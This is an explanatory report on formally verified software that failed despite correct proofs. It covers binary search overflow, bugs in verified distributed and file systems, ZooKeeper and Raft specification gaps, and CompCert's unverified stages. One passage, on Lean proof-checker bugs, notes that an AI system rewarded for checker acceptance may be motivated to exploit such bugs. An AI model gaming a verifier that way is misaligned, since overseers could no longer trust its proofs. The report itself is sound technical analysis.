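# Formally verified systems that failed because of wrong environment assumptions

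## What does a proof about a system say, and what does it take for granted?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precise description of what it should do. Unlike testing, which checks one input at a time, a proof covers every input, including those nobody thought to try. Engineers use formal verification where mistakes can have serious consequences, in operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic code and the programs that hold money on blockchains. Some of these systems have failed even though their proofs contained no mistakes.

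A verification has four parts. The model describes the system in a language exact enough for logic, and is usually the program's text plus rules for what each instruction does. The specification states, in the same language, what the system should do. The proof is a series of small logical steps from the model to the specification. The proof checker is a program that confirms each step, so nobody has to do it by hand. The checker's core is usually much shorter than the proofs it processes, which *Trusting Computations* (2012) gives as the reason people find the core easy to inspect and trust.

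A finite proof can cover an unlimited number of runs. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe the usual method, which is to find an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad outcome. Each of these facts concerns one state or one step, so a person or a tool can establish it from the code alone. Induction on the number of steps then extends the conclusion to every run, however long.

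A proof about a system is carried out entirely within a model of that system. *Computational Logic* (2017) compares this to schoolbook physics, where ignoring friction is harmless in some problems and ruins others. Similarly, a proof about too unrealistic a model will miss whole kinds of failure. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) relays a point from Avra Cohn, who worked on proofs about hardware, that verification relates a mathematical abstraction of the chip to one of the designers' intentions, so the physical chip is not part of the theorem.

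### The form of the claim

Every result of this kind has the same shape:

A, S ⊢ G

The sign in the middle means that one can prove the statement on its right from those on its left. S is the description of the system. G is the guarantee, the property that the proof establishes about the modelled system. A is the set of environment assumptions, statements about the world outside the verified code that the proof takes as true, such as that the disk keeps what the program wrote to it or that callers pass only sorted lists.

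The split between A and S comes from requirements engineering, the study of how to state what a system is for. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) credits it to Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who wrote that domain assumptions and a specification of the machine must together entail what the stakeholders want. Their S states what the machine must do, while S in a program proof usually describes what the code does. The logic is the same in both, and the warning that *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) draws from Zave and Jackson's version also applies to program proofs. When the domain assumptions are incomplete or false, the requirement can fail even though the specification looks correct.

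*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) reproduces Axel van Lamsweerde's example of a train whose passengers want the doors shut while it is moving. The software can only read measuredSpeed and set doorsState, so its requirement is that doorsState be "closed" whenever measuredSpeed is not zero. Giving the passengers what they want also depends on three assumptions: a moving train has non-zero speed, the sensor reads non-zero whenever the speed is non-zero, and the doors are physically shut whenever doorsState is "closed". If the wheels lock on an icy rail and the train slides, a sensor that counts wheel turns reads zero, and the software can open the doors of the moving train without violating its specification.

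A proof checker can confirm that G follows from A and S. To conclude that the running system has the property G, someone also has to establish, by means other than proof, that A is true where the system runs and that S accurately describes what runs there. If A is false, the theorem still holds, but it leaves open whether the system will behave normally or fail disastrously.

The verification boundary is the line between the code that a proof covers and everything the proof assumes. The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold for the running system, including specifications, tools and hardware. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), which presents a language for writing drivers with machine-checked proofs, calls the trusted computing base the main threat to the validity of any verification result. Its own trusted computing base includes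 the theorem prover HOL4, the processor's conformity to the official Arm specification, an unverified program that links the compiled driver to library code, and an operating-system kernel that must not malfunction. *Pre-QED* (2026), which describes a project called OSS-Verify, lists the theorem statements first, since a proof establishes only what they state. The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, two of the best-known verified systems, depend on similar assumptions.

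### Binary search, proved and broken

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range it searches. The program keeps two positions, left and right, compares the target with the entry midway between them, and discards the half that cannot contain the target. Its invariant is that the target, if it is in the list, lies between left and right.

*Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) reports that when Jon Bentley asked professional programmers to write a binary search, about 90% of them still had bugs after half an hour of testing and fixing. Bentley's own version, in the book *Programming Pearls* (1986), came with a proof from the invariant, done by hand and not checked by machine. The proof was correct as an argument about whole numbers, but the program contained a bug that went unnoticed for some twenty years. Joshua Bloch publicised it in 2006 in a post on Google's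 research blog, after the same bug had been in Java's standard library for about nine years.

The fault is in the line that computes the midpoint as (left + right) / 2. A signed 32-bit integer, the ordinary kind in Java, can hold values up to 2,147,483,647. When a sum goes past that, the machine keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here amounts to subtracting 4,294,967,296. Take left = 1,500,000,000 and right = 2,000,000,000:

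| | Ideal integers | 32-bit signed integers |
|---|---|---|
| left + right | 3,500,000,000 | −794,967,296 |
| midpoint | 1,750,000,000 | −397,483,648 |

No list has an entry at position −397,483,648, so Java stops the program with an error, while a C program may read memory outside the list. Both positions and the true midpoint fit in 32 bits, but the intermediate sum does not. *Loop invariants* (2012) points this out and recommends the usual fix, left + (right − left) / 2. With the same numbers, that gives 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000, and no intermediate value exceeds the limit. The original formula can fail only on lists with more than about a billion entries, which is why decades of testing on smaller machines never exposed the error.

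Bentley's proof is correct for mathematical integers. It assumed that the computer's integers behave the same way, which is false for very large lists. Python's standard library still computes the midpoint by the old formula and always gets the right answer, because Python's integers grow as needed. Dasdan calls that code vulnerable, arguing that programmers will copy it into C, Java or Rust. One could equally say that the assumption is true in Python and false in Java, and that the program text alone is not enough to tell whether it holds.

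A machine-checked proof would have caught the bug only if somebody had written the integer limit into the claim. Dasdan verified 21 binary search programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Dafny's basic integers have no upper limit, so Dasdan added a line asserting that the calculation stays at or below 2,147,483,647. The prover then rejected the old formula, which satisfies everything else in the specification, and accepted the repaired one. The successful proof still assumes that the caller supplies a sorted list whose length fits in 32 bits. It also covers only the Dafny code, so confidence in Dasdan's Python versions rests on their close correspondence to that code and on some 9,500 tests.

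### Five ways for the conclusion to fail

The overflow is a case of a false environment assumption, meaning that the proof is valid but relies on a false statement about the world outside the code. Security proofs make many assumptions about the environment, often about what an attacker can compute. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of RSA encryption, whose security depends on nobody being able to factor large numbers efficiently. A sufficiently large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would make that assumption false, even though the proofs that rely on it would still be valid.

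A wrong component specification is a closely related problem, but the error is in the description of one particular part. Proofs about large programs rarely include every library and system call. For the unverified parts, they rely on component specifications, which describe what each part does. Suppose a verified program sorts a list with a library routine and then searches it, and its proof relies on the routine putting numbers in increasing order. JavaScript's built-in sort compares entries as text unless the programmer supplies a different comparison, so it puts 10 before 9. A binary search for 10 that looks first at the 9 discards everything to its left and reports that 10 is absent. The proof that the search works on sorted lists is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because the list isn't in increasing numerical order.

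Sometimes the proof holds and its assumptions are true, but the guarantee omits something the users needed. If a search program's specification requires only a position where the target occurs, the program may return any of several duplicates, even when the user wanted the first. Böhme's example of a missing property is Bitcoin's consensus protocol. It has proofs of safety and liveness (roughly, that the participants do not come to conflicting decisions and that they keep making progress), but its confirmations become unreliable if an attacker splits the network. An engineer could also describe that case as a false assumption that the network stays connected. Which description fits depends on what the original theorem stated.

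A simpler kind of failure is a fault in code that the proof never covered. Verified code usually reaches the operating system, the disk and the network through a shim, a thin layer of unverified code. If the shim drops the last digit of the number a user typed, a correct binary search will look for the wrong number.

The remaining possibility is that the proof checker is unsound and accepts a proof that doesn't hold. On 25 July 2026 somebody published what looked like a machine-checked disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), it was accepted by both the core checker of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and an independent checker called Nanoda. Three days later a programmer traced the error to a bug in Lean's core. According to the release notes for that day's repair (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could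 get the core to accept a proof of any statement. Nanoda had a different bug, and a single file could exploit both. Lean's developers had repaired another such bug, found with the help of an AI model, six days earlier (Lean, 2026). Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. The developers of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, keep a public catalogue of critical bugs going back to version 8.0.

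These exploits took deliberate effort. An engineer proving their own code correct has no motive to attack the checker, but an AI system rewarded whenever the checker accepts its output may well have one. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects more such exploits because AI systems are so good at finding them.

This report covers failures caused by false environment assumptions and wrong component specifications. Missing properties, uncovered code and unsound checkers are useful for contrast, because news reports about the failure of a "verified" system seldom make clear which of the five problems occurred, and the remedies differ. A better proof checker, for example, would not have prevented the binary search bug.

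### The fine print

Toby Murray and Paul van Oorschot turned this into a general argument in 2018, and Böhme presents it alongside related work by Cormac Herley and van Oorschot. A proof is deductive, so if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true, without any need for observation. "This system is secure" is an empirical claim that a single successful attack can refute. Deduction alone therefore cannot establish it. The argument also needs a premise about the world, which people can support only by observation. Herley and van Oorschot conclude that nobody can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks, and that people often make the mistake of treating mathematical guarantees as properties of real systems.

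Murray and van Oorschot compare understanding a formal guarantee to reading the fine print of a contract. The main claim is short, but how much it guarantees depends on conditions that few customers will study. Studying them is also hard. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a full week with seL4's correctness proof to prepare two lectures on it.

If anything, the comparison to fine print understates the problem, because some assumptions are never written out as conditions. A checker will reject a proof that uses an unstated premise, so in that sense the list of assumptions is complete, but much of A can be built into S. Bentley's argument did not state that integers have no upper limit. That assumption was part of what "integer" meant in the model, so a reader could have checked every stated condition without finding it.

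Böhme accepts the gap between formal claims and real systems but thinks Herley and van Oorschot give up too soon on narrowing it. Böhme proposes treating each successful attack on a verified system as a counterexample, repairing the system and the method that missed the flaw, and then looking for the next counterexample. This should make assumptions more accurate over time, but nobody can use it to determine how many false ones remain.

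### An older dispute

Computer scientists were debating this before much verified software existed. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read, doubt, simplify, teach and use its proof. They claimed that because proofs about programs are long, dull and unreadable, no such process would ever take place for them, and program verification was therefore "bound to fail".

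As a forecast, this argument did badly. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) cited a verified C compiler and a verified operating-system kernel, and said that formalisation brings the rate of defects in proofs below what any other process achieves. A proof checker is not prone to lapses of attention, and its checks can be repeated on demand. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, have nonetheless restated the argument against the hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Much of the new paper concerns whether unreadable proofs are useful to mathematicians, which matters less for a kernel or a compiler, but its questions about who checks the checker and who checks the definitions apply there too.

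A proof can depend on a condition that its definitions leave out. Euler's formula, for example, is that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2 for a solid with flat faces. Euler's proof assumed that the solid was in one piece with no holes or cavities, at a time when mathematicians had no terms for stating such a condition. A picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued for another century before they settled which solids the theorem covered. Bentley's proof of binary search made a similar unstated assumption, that integers never overflow.

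The philosopher James Fetzer made a narrower objection in 1988 that has lasted better. A proof relates formal objects to one another, so it cannot establish that a formal object matches a physical machine. Fetzer saw no special difficulty when a program is meant for an abstract machine, but when it is meant for a real one, the question becomes "How do we verify the verifiers?" (quoted in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, 2016), and each answer raises the same question again. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes this regress for specifications. Checking mechanically that a formal statement captures an informal idea requires a second formal statement of the idea, which must be checked in turn, so eventually a person has to judge. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) observes that learning the model from data does not remove the problem,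 because the learned model must itself be checked against reality.

The usual reply accepts Fetzer's logic but disputes his conclusion, because a proof narrows doubt to its assumptions. Without a proof, the claim that no input ever causes a violation rests on the tests people have run, and the fault could be anywhere. Kang and Kim argue that after a proof, the remaining risk is whether the checker is sound, the underlying theory is consistent, the definitions are adequate, and the model matches the deployed system.

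To trust a proof that no run of the system goes wrong, it is enough that the underlying theory is consistent. If some run did go wrong, the theory could also prove that by following the finite run step by step, and would contradict itself. Kang and Kim add that everything except the match with the deployed system can be shared across many proofs. That seems right for the checker and the theory, but doubtful for definitions, because engineers usually write a specification for one system and few outsiders read it.

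Kallel and El Louadi have measured how far the narrowing can go in mathematics, rather than software. In ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, the machine-checked proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, while the statements a person must read to know what they prove came to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statements were still difficult to read, partly because they introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of using those in the standard library. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that one 223-line statement would take an afternoon to read, but days to work through for someone who is both a specialist in the relevant mathematics and fluent in Lean.

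## Where were the bugs in verified distributed systems and file systems?

If a proof narrows doubt to its assumptions, the faults in a verified system should be in those assumptions and not in the verified code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

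A distributed system runs on several computers that cooperate over a network. The three systems in the study keep copies of the same data on several servers, called replicas, so the service continues if one crashes. A protocol specifies which messages the replicas exchange and how each replica must respond. These protocols are hard to program because the network may lose, repeat or reorder messages, and a server may crash partway through any step.

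IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, uses a protocol called MultiPaxos. Verdi, from the University of Washington, uses Raft, which does the same job and was designed to be easier to understand. Both teams set out to prove linearizability, roughly that clients cannot tell the group of replicas from a single server handling one request at a time. Chapar, from MIT, stores values under names and guarantees causal consistency, a weaker property under which a client that sees an effect can also see its cause. The IronFleet team verified its code in Dafny. The other two teams used Coq, which can translate verified programs into OCaml, an ordinary programming language.

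Fonseca and colleagues read each system's code and documentation, identified its assumptions, and tried to violate them. They wrote a fuzzer, a tool that tests a program with unusual inputs and events, to duplicate and reorder network packets and make disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also looked for bugs already known from unverified systems. They did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the reasoning core of the provers. The developers confirmed every problem they reported, though one team disputed that its problem was a bug.

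| Location of bugs | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Nine of the eleven shim bugs could crash or hang a server. IronFleet had no shim bugs and the fewest unverified components.

### Four false assumptions

Verdi's clients send requests over TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes reliably and in order but does not mark where one request ends and the next begins. A server reads the stream with the system call recv, which returns whatever bytes have arrived, even if they are only part of a request. Verdi's programmers assumed that one call would return one whole request. When only part had arrived, the shim tried to decode it, raised an exception and crashed the server (bug V1). The proof concerns what a server does with requests once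 it has them, and that part worked as proved. The remedy is to collect bytes until the request is complete.

Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a simpler method that may lose, reorder or repeat packets. The published algorithm behind Chapar assumes a reliable network. Before applying an update, a server checks that it has already applied every update on which the new one depends. A repeated packet passes this check, because everything it depends on arrived long ago. Fonseca and colleagues built a test in which this breaks causal consistency (bug C1):

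1. Client A sets "key" to "NA", and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and responds by setting "key-effect" to "Reply".
3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to the server that client C uses, and the server applies it again, so "key" goes back to "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" under "key-effect" but "NA" under "key".

C sees an answer to a request it has not seen. Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds as long as the communication properties stated in their model hold. That is correct, but UDP does not satisfy those properties, so the theorem did not help here. The developers suggested several fixes, including replacing UDP, which would make the model's assumption true, and extending the model to cover reordering, which would let the proof rely on a weaker assumption.

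Verdi also has to survive crashes, so each server logs events to disk. After every 1,000 events, it saves a snapshot of its whole state and empties the log. The safe order is to write the new snapshot, delete the old one, and then empty the log. Verdi's shim erased the contents of the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those two steps destroyed the data (bug V4). The programmers had assumed that the whole sequence of disk operations either happens or doesn't. They made a similar assumption about single writes, but a crash during a write could leave an incomplete entry at the end of the log, and the server then crashed each time it tried to restart. An administrator could fix that by deleting the incomplete entry, but could not easily recover a lost snapshot.

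The fourth bug (V8) was in code that Coq had generated from verified source. A replica that falls behind asks the leader, the server in charge, for the log entries it missed. Verdi's developers had already dealt with two problems this caused. A replica about 200 requests behind could receive a packet too big for its buffer, and one about 2,500 behind needed a packet too big to send. With those changes in place, Fonseca and colleagues let a replica fall more than 500,000 requests behind, and the leader crashed.

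The function that collects the missing entries calls itself once for each entry, and every call has to wait for the next one to finish. The computer keeps the waiting calls on the stack, an area of memory with a fixed limit. In Coq, the function is a mathematical object with no stack, so the false assumption that memory for pending calls never runs out was built into the model, like the unlimited integers in Bentley's proof of binary search. When the stack overflows and the leader crashes, another replica takes over, receives the same request from the straggler and can crash in turn, which can bring down the whole service. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim bugs because they put the fault in the runtime that executes the code, but the crashing function was inside the verification boundary.

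Another Chapar bug came from undocumented behaviour in an OCaml library. To send a message, Chapar calls a library function that converts data to bytes and passes them to the network. If the message exceeds the UDP size limit, the function reports an error but leaves the beginning of the message in an internal buffer, and the next message is added to those bytes. In one test, this produced a well-formed packet containing a command that no client had issued, and other servers accepted and stored the command. Even a careful engineer writing a component specification from the library's manual would have got this behaviour wrong.

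### The duplicates that IronFleet's specification allowed

When a client gets no reply from a server, it can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost, so it sends the request again. If the request was "add one to the counter", a server that executes both copies gives the wrong total. Most replication software therefore provides exactly-once behaviour by numbering each client's requests and ignoring repeats.

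IronFleet's server included duplicate detection, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the detection off by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification (bug I1). They also combined the specification with the one for IronFleet's example counter application and obtained a machine-checked proof that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

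The developers replied that their understanding of linearizability does not include exactly-once behaviour, that they had known the specification lacked it, and that the application running on the servers could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect such a library to handle repeats. Users of IronFleet as released would not have received wrong answers, because the code ignored duplicates. But if a programmer had later broken the duplicate detection by accident, the verifier would still have reported success. In the previous section's terms, this is a missing property, and the disagreement over what "linearizable" means shows how easily readers can believe that a proof covers such a property. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the study,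 says a key-value store would be hard to prove correct on top of such a specification, and recommends verifying an application to expose gaps.

The other specification bug was a simple mistake. A sample Chapar client was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. Instead, it checked for the post a second time, so the check always succeeded.

IronFleet's three tool bugs could have hidden much larger errors. Its distribution paired a 64-bit copy of Z3, the prover that Dafny uses, with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed whenever it ran. Dafny then printed one message reporting zero errors and another reporting that the prover had died. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading after the first message, so it would report success and compile any program. A separate bug made Dafny report success when a user interrupted it. Neither bug was in the prover's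 logic, so a sounder proof checker would not have prevented them.

### Testing the parts next to the proof

Fonseca and colleagues used their findings to build a toolkit called PK, which tests only the unverified components that interact with verified code. For Verdi, three small programs replace the verified code and use the shim directly. They check whether messages between servers arrive unaltered, whether messages between clients and servers do, and whether the log is intact after a recovery. While they run, a fuzzer produces events that the operating system's rules permit but ordinary testing seldom triggers, such as repeated packets, incomplete disk writes and unexpected errors. PK also runs the verification tools on programs that should fail verification and reports a problem if any pass.

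For specifications, PK uses negative testing, which means deliberately breaking a program to see whether it still verifies. If it does, the specification may omit something. PK alters Dafny code at random by changing part of a condition, blocking an update to a data structure or disabling a statement. The researchers tried this on three IronFleet functions that handle requests. It took an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to produce a version of each that had lost its duplicate detection and still verified. The search can be slow because IronFleet's behaviour is described at two levels, and a change has to match at both before the program will verify. A developer also has to choose which functions to alter. Negative testing can reveal behaviour that is in the code but not in the specification, but it cannot reveal a requirement missing from both.

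PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the faulty check in Chapar's sample client and the false success after an interruption. Since the researchers designed PK around bugs they already knew, that score is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs PK would find in another system.

The study's main limits are its small number of bugs and its coverage of only three research prototypes, and the researchers urge care in generalising. Most production systems run several threads (parallel strands of execution) within a server, but none of these three did. For comparison, the researchers also sampled 555 bug reports from one year of the unverified systems LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Twelve reports concerned the protocols, with at least one from each system. The researchers warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are mostly much larger than the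 verified ones, do far more and have many more users to report problems.

Even so, finding no protocol bugs after such a long search is good evidence for the proofs, and an earlier study of compilers reached similar conclusions. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. A verified component violates its specification only if a programmer makes a mistake and a flaw in the verifier hides that particular mistake. An error in the specification matters only if it permits the faulty behaviour. The shim has no such redundancy, so one mistake there is enough to cause a bug.

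### Two verified file systems

Three of Verdi's bugs came from wrong assumptions about what a disk holds after a crash, and verified file systems are meant to guarantee what survives a crash. FSCQ, developed at MIT, has a machine-checked proof that it recovers correctly from crashes. *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018) introduced CrashMonkey, a tool that runs a few file operations, simulates a crash, and compares the surviving files with what should be there. Programs call fsync or fdatasync to tell a file system to put data safely on disk. Running 300 very short tests on FSCQ exposed a loss of data. The failing test wrote four kilobytes to a file and saved them, wrote four more, called fdatasync, and then simulated a crash. The file should have held eight kilobytes, but it held four.

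The 2018 paper traces the bug to an optimisation in the binding, a layer of unverified code that connects FSCQ's Haskell program to code written in C. Its journal version, *CrashMonkey and ACE* (Mohan and colleagues, 2019), repeats that finding. FSCQ's developers acknowledged the bug and changed the code.

The developers explained the same data loss differently to Kim and colleagues (2020), who had reproduced it with another tool in *Finding Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework*. The developers said that FSCQ's specification of fdatasync is weaker than many people suppose. After a crash, a file may contain either everything written to it or nothing, and a program that needs its data on disk must call fsync. On that reading, losing the data did not violate the guarantee.

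Kim and colleagues found a second bug, in which a directory disappeared after a call to fsync. A developer wrote about this bug that the proofs "don't cover mixing direct and logged writes", two ways in which FSCQ can put data on disk, and that FSCQ did not save logged writes correctly. The fix turned off logged writes, and the CrashMonkey paper cites the same code change as the fix for the bug it reports.

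The CrashMonkey researchers located the fault in the unverified binding, but that is only part of the explanation. The accounts are consistent if the optimisation led ordinary programs into a combination of writes that no theorem covered. The specification of fdatasync also differed from what users expected, which MIT's lecture notes list among the specification problems of verified systems. The notes also mention other bugs in FSCQ's Haskell shim, including one in which it called the wrong verified function.

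Yxv6 is another verified file system. Its proof shows that the disk after a crash is always in a state that the specification allows. Kim and colleagues found that renaming an empty directory to the name of a full one, which the file system should refuse to do, deleted the full one and its files. They also found that after a program enlarged a file and called fsync, a crash could return the file to its old size. Yxv6's developers confirmed both bugs and attributed them to unverified code that connects the file system to Linux, not to the specification or the proof. CrashMonkey had also tested Yxv6, but only with one main operation at a time, and each of these bugs takes at least two to trigger.

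### When only the design has been checked

In the systems above, the proofs cover the source code of the running program. Far more often, engineers check a design and then write the program by hand. They commonly describe the design in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system's state may change from one step to the next. A model checker then explores every state the design can reach within chosen limits, such as three servers and two crashes. This checks the design but does not directly check the program.

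ZooKeeper, a coordination service that many distributed systems rely on, has TLA+ specifications of both its protocol and its implementation. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the implementation's specification with the Java code. When a new leader takes over, every other server, called a follower, has to record the number of the leader's term, called an epoch, and accept the leader's transaction history. The protocol requires a follower to do both in one indivisible step, and the specification describes them that way. The Java code records the epoch first and then hands the transactions to another thread, which writes them to disk later. If the follower crashes before that write finishes, it restarts with the new epoch number but without the transactions. The specification doesn't include this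 state, so the model checker could never examine it.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect of this omission. Checking the existing specification for 24 hours covered some 2.3 billion distinct states and found no violation. They then wrote a version that split the step into its real parts and included the threads, and they simplified the parts of the protocol they were not studying to keep the work manageable. Checking this version found a violation in 11 seconds. They found six severe bugs in ZooKeeper 3.9.1, with consequences including lost and inconsistent data, and the original specification could not have revealed five of them.

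Repairing the bugs was harder than finding them. Ouyang and colleagues checked four fixes that programmers had proposed, and all four failed within five minutes. They eventually changed the protocol too, dropping the indivisible step and requiring only that a follower store the history before it records the epoch, which is much easier to program. ZooKeeper's developers have adopted the verified fixes. Other systems probably have the same gap, since the TLA+ specifications that Ouyang and colleagues inspected for MongoDB, etcd and three other systems also often leave out threads within a server.

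Raft has been checked more than almost any other protocol, including with a machine-checked proof. In 2026 Lim, Primi and Padhye reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested. They work for Antithesis, which sells the testing platform they used and so benefits from such findings. They name four of the implementations but give details only for HashiCorp Raft, for which they also published a bug report and their test program.

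In the test, three servers receive a stream of random commands, and each keeps a short fingerprint of all the commands it has applied. If two servers have applied the same number of commands but have different fingerprints, their copies of the data have diverged. Network faults alone were enough to cause this divergence.

The worst bug in HashiCorp Raft resembles those in ZooKeeper. Raft is designed on the assumption that a server handles one event at a time. HashiCorp Raft mostly does this, but to save time it uses a separate thread for heartbeats, the short messages a leader sends to show that it is still running. Suppose server B has won the election for term 8, but server A has not yet been notified and still acts as leader for term 7. A receives a command from a client and starts to prepare a log entry. Before A finishes, a heartbeat from B arrives, and the second thread changes A's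 term number to 8. A then labels its entry with term 8 and sends it out, while B may put a different command at the same position with the same label. Raft relies on two entries with the same position and term being identical, so nothing detects the conflict and the servers apply different commands.

The two other bugs in HashiCorp Raft can leave a server or the whole group unable to make progress. Both are in features that the TLA+ specification omits: transferring leadership on request and sending a server a snapshot to bring it up to date. The original Raft paper specifies when a server that receives a snapshot should discard its old log. HashiCorp Raft kept the log, so the server could reject new entries and receive fresh snapshots indefinitely.

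In HashiCorp Raft, programmers wrote the protocol code by hand, and the protocol itself failed. Verdi also runs Raft, but its servers run protocol code that Coq generates from the verified source. Fonseca and colleagues found no error in Verdi's implementation of the protocol, though its servers crashed and lost data because of mistakes in the shim and limits on memory. Lim and colleagues' conclusion that engineers verify a model and not the implementation, even with machine-checked proofs, is therefore true of HashiCorp Raft but too broad as a general rule.

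## What went wrong around verified compilers and language runtimes?

Verdi's developers proved their protocol code correct in Coq, but the servers ran an OCaml translation of it, and the leader crashed when the translated code ran out of stack space. Almost every verified program depends on some translation like this. A compiler turns source code into processor instructions, and a language runtime is a library that manages the compiled program's memory and input. A fault in either can make a correct program misbehave, as a bug in the compiler for the smart-contract language Vyper did in 2023.

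One remedy is to verify the compiler as well. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, has a machine-checked proof in Coq.

### Where CompCert's theorem starts and stops

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states the theorem that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. Undefined behaviour means operations for which the C standard sets no rules, such as reading past the end of an array. Observable behaviour includes the program's calls to outside functions and their order. A compiler that refused every program would satisfy this theorem. CompCert would violate it only by compiling a program that runs without undefined behaviour into code whose observable behaviour differs from the source's.

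The theorem covers the middle of the journey from a text file to a running program:

| Stage | Inside the proof? |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing the text and splitting it into symbols | No |
| Parsing | Largely |
| Elaboration, which simplifies the program and adds types | No |
| Type checking | Largely |
| Optimisation and translation into abstract assembly | Yes |
| Expanding pseudo-instructions | No |
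| Printing the assembly text | No |
| Assembling and linking, by other tools such as gcc | No |

The verified stages produce a data structure that describes an assembly program. Some of its entries correspond to real processor instructions, but others are pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", which unverified OCaml code expands into several real instructions. More unverified code then prints the result as text for an assembler.

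At the other end of the compiler, an error in elaboration gives the verified stages the wrong program, and translating it correctly preserves the error. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a test program with a global array t of three bytes. Inside a function, one line declares a second t of four bytes and then an array s as large as t. The C standard makes s four bytes long, but CompCert used the global t and made s three bytes long.

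Two correct proofs may not fit together. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the seL4 kernel, has argued against relying on CompCert to complete seL4's proof. The projects use different logics, and nobody can be certain that they make the same assumptions about what C programs mean.

### Testing with random programs

The test suite for CompCert-KVX, a version of CompCert for a Kalray processor, uses Csmith and a similar tool to generate random C programs. It compiles each program with both gcc and CompCert-KVX, runs the results, and reports an error if their final checksums differ. A difference shows that something needs investigating, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance.

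In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing CompCert and other compilers with Csmith. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation passes, according to *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a blog post about a later system. Monniaux and Boulmé cite the same experiments for bugs in unverified parts of the back end, which produces assembly. One of those bugs made CompCert emit an address offset too large for a PowerPC processor. The assembler rejected it with an error message instead of producing a faulty program.

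Monniaux and Boulmé, who helped build CompCert-KVX, later examined everything that CompCert relies on without proof, using its record of code changes to identify past bugs. They found the same division, with no bugs in the verified parts. Two bugs were in elaboration, a few concerned the meaning of instructions, and most were in the final steps that expand and print assembly.

### Three kinds of bug in the last steps

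The printing code has a separate handwritten case for each instruction. If a case produces nonsense, the assembler rejects it and little harm results. The dangerous mistakes produce a different but legal instruction, which the assembler accepts. CompCert printed some fused multiply-add instructions, which calculate a × b + c in one step, with their operands in the wrong order. Exchanging the last two operands, for example, turns 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 into 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. The bug survived because CompCert uses these instructions only when the programmer explicitly requests them in the source code. Randomly generated programs exposed a similar bug in CompCert-KVX, which printed "and" for "nand", an operation that gives exactly the opposite result.

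The second kind of bug was in the pseudo-instruction that copies a block of memory. Programmers can request it directly, and CompCert also uses it to copy structures, which are groups of variables stored together. Its expansion depends on the block's size and alignment in memory, and it needs scratch registers, which hold intermediate values inside the processor. If a scratch register also holds an address, writing an intermediate value there can destroy the address while the copy still needs it. CompCert must check for such overlaps, but its check was wrong on the ARM, AArch64, PowerPC and RISC-V architectures. Programs compiled, assembled and linked without errors, but the resulting code was incorrect.

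This routine lay outside the proof partly because CompCert models memory as separate blocks, and a pointer as a block's name plus a position within it, whereas real memory is one long row of numbered bytes. Some instructions that make copying fast are also hard to describe in this model, so the developers described the operation as a whole and trusted the code that carries it out.

That description is a component specification, and the third kind of bug was in its frame condition, which defines what an operation leaves unchanged. For each pseudo-instruction, a Coq file lists the registers that its expansion may overwrite. The expansion is in a separate OCaml file, and a developer who changes one must remember to change the other. On AArch64, ARM and RISC-V, the Coq file omitted registers that the expansions overwrote.

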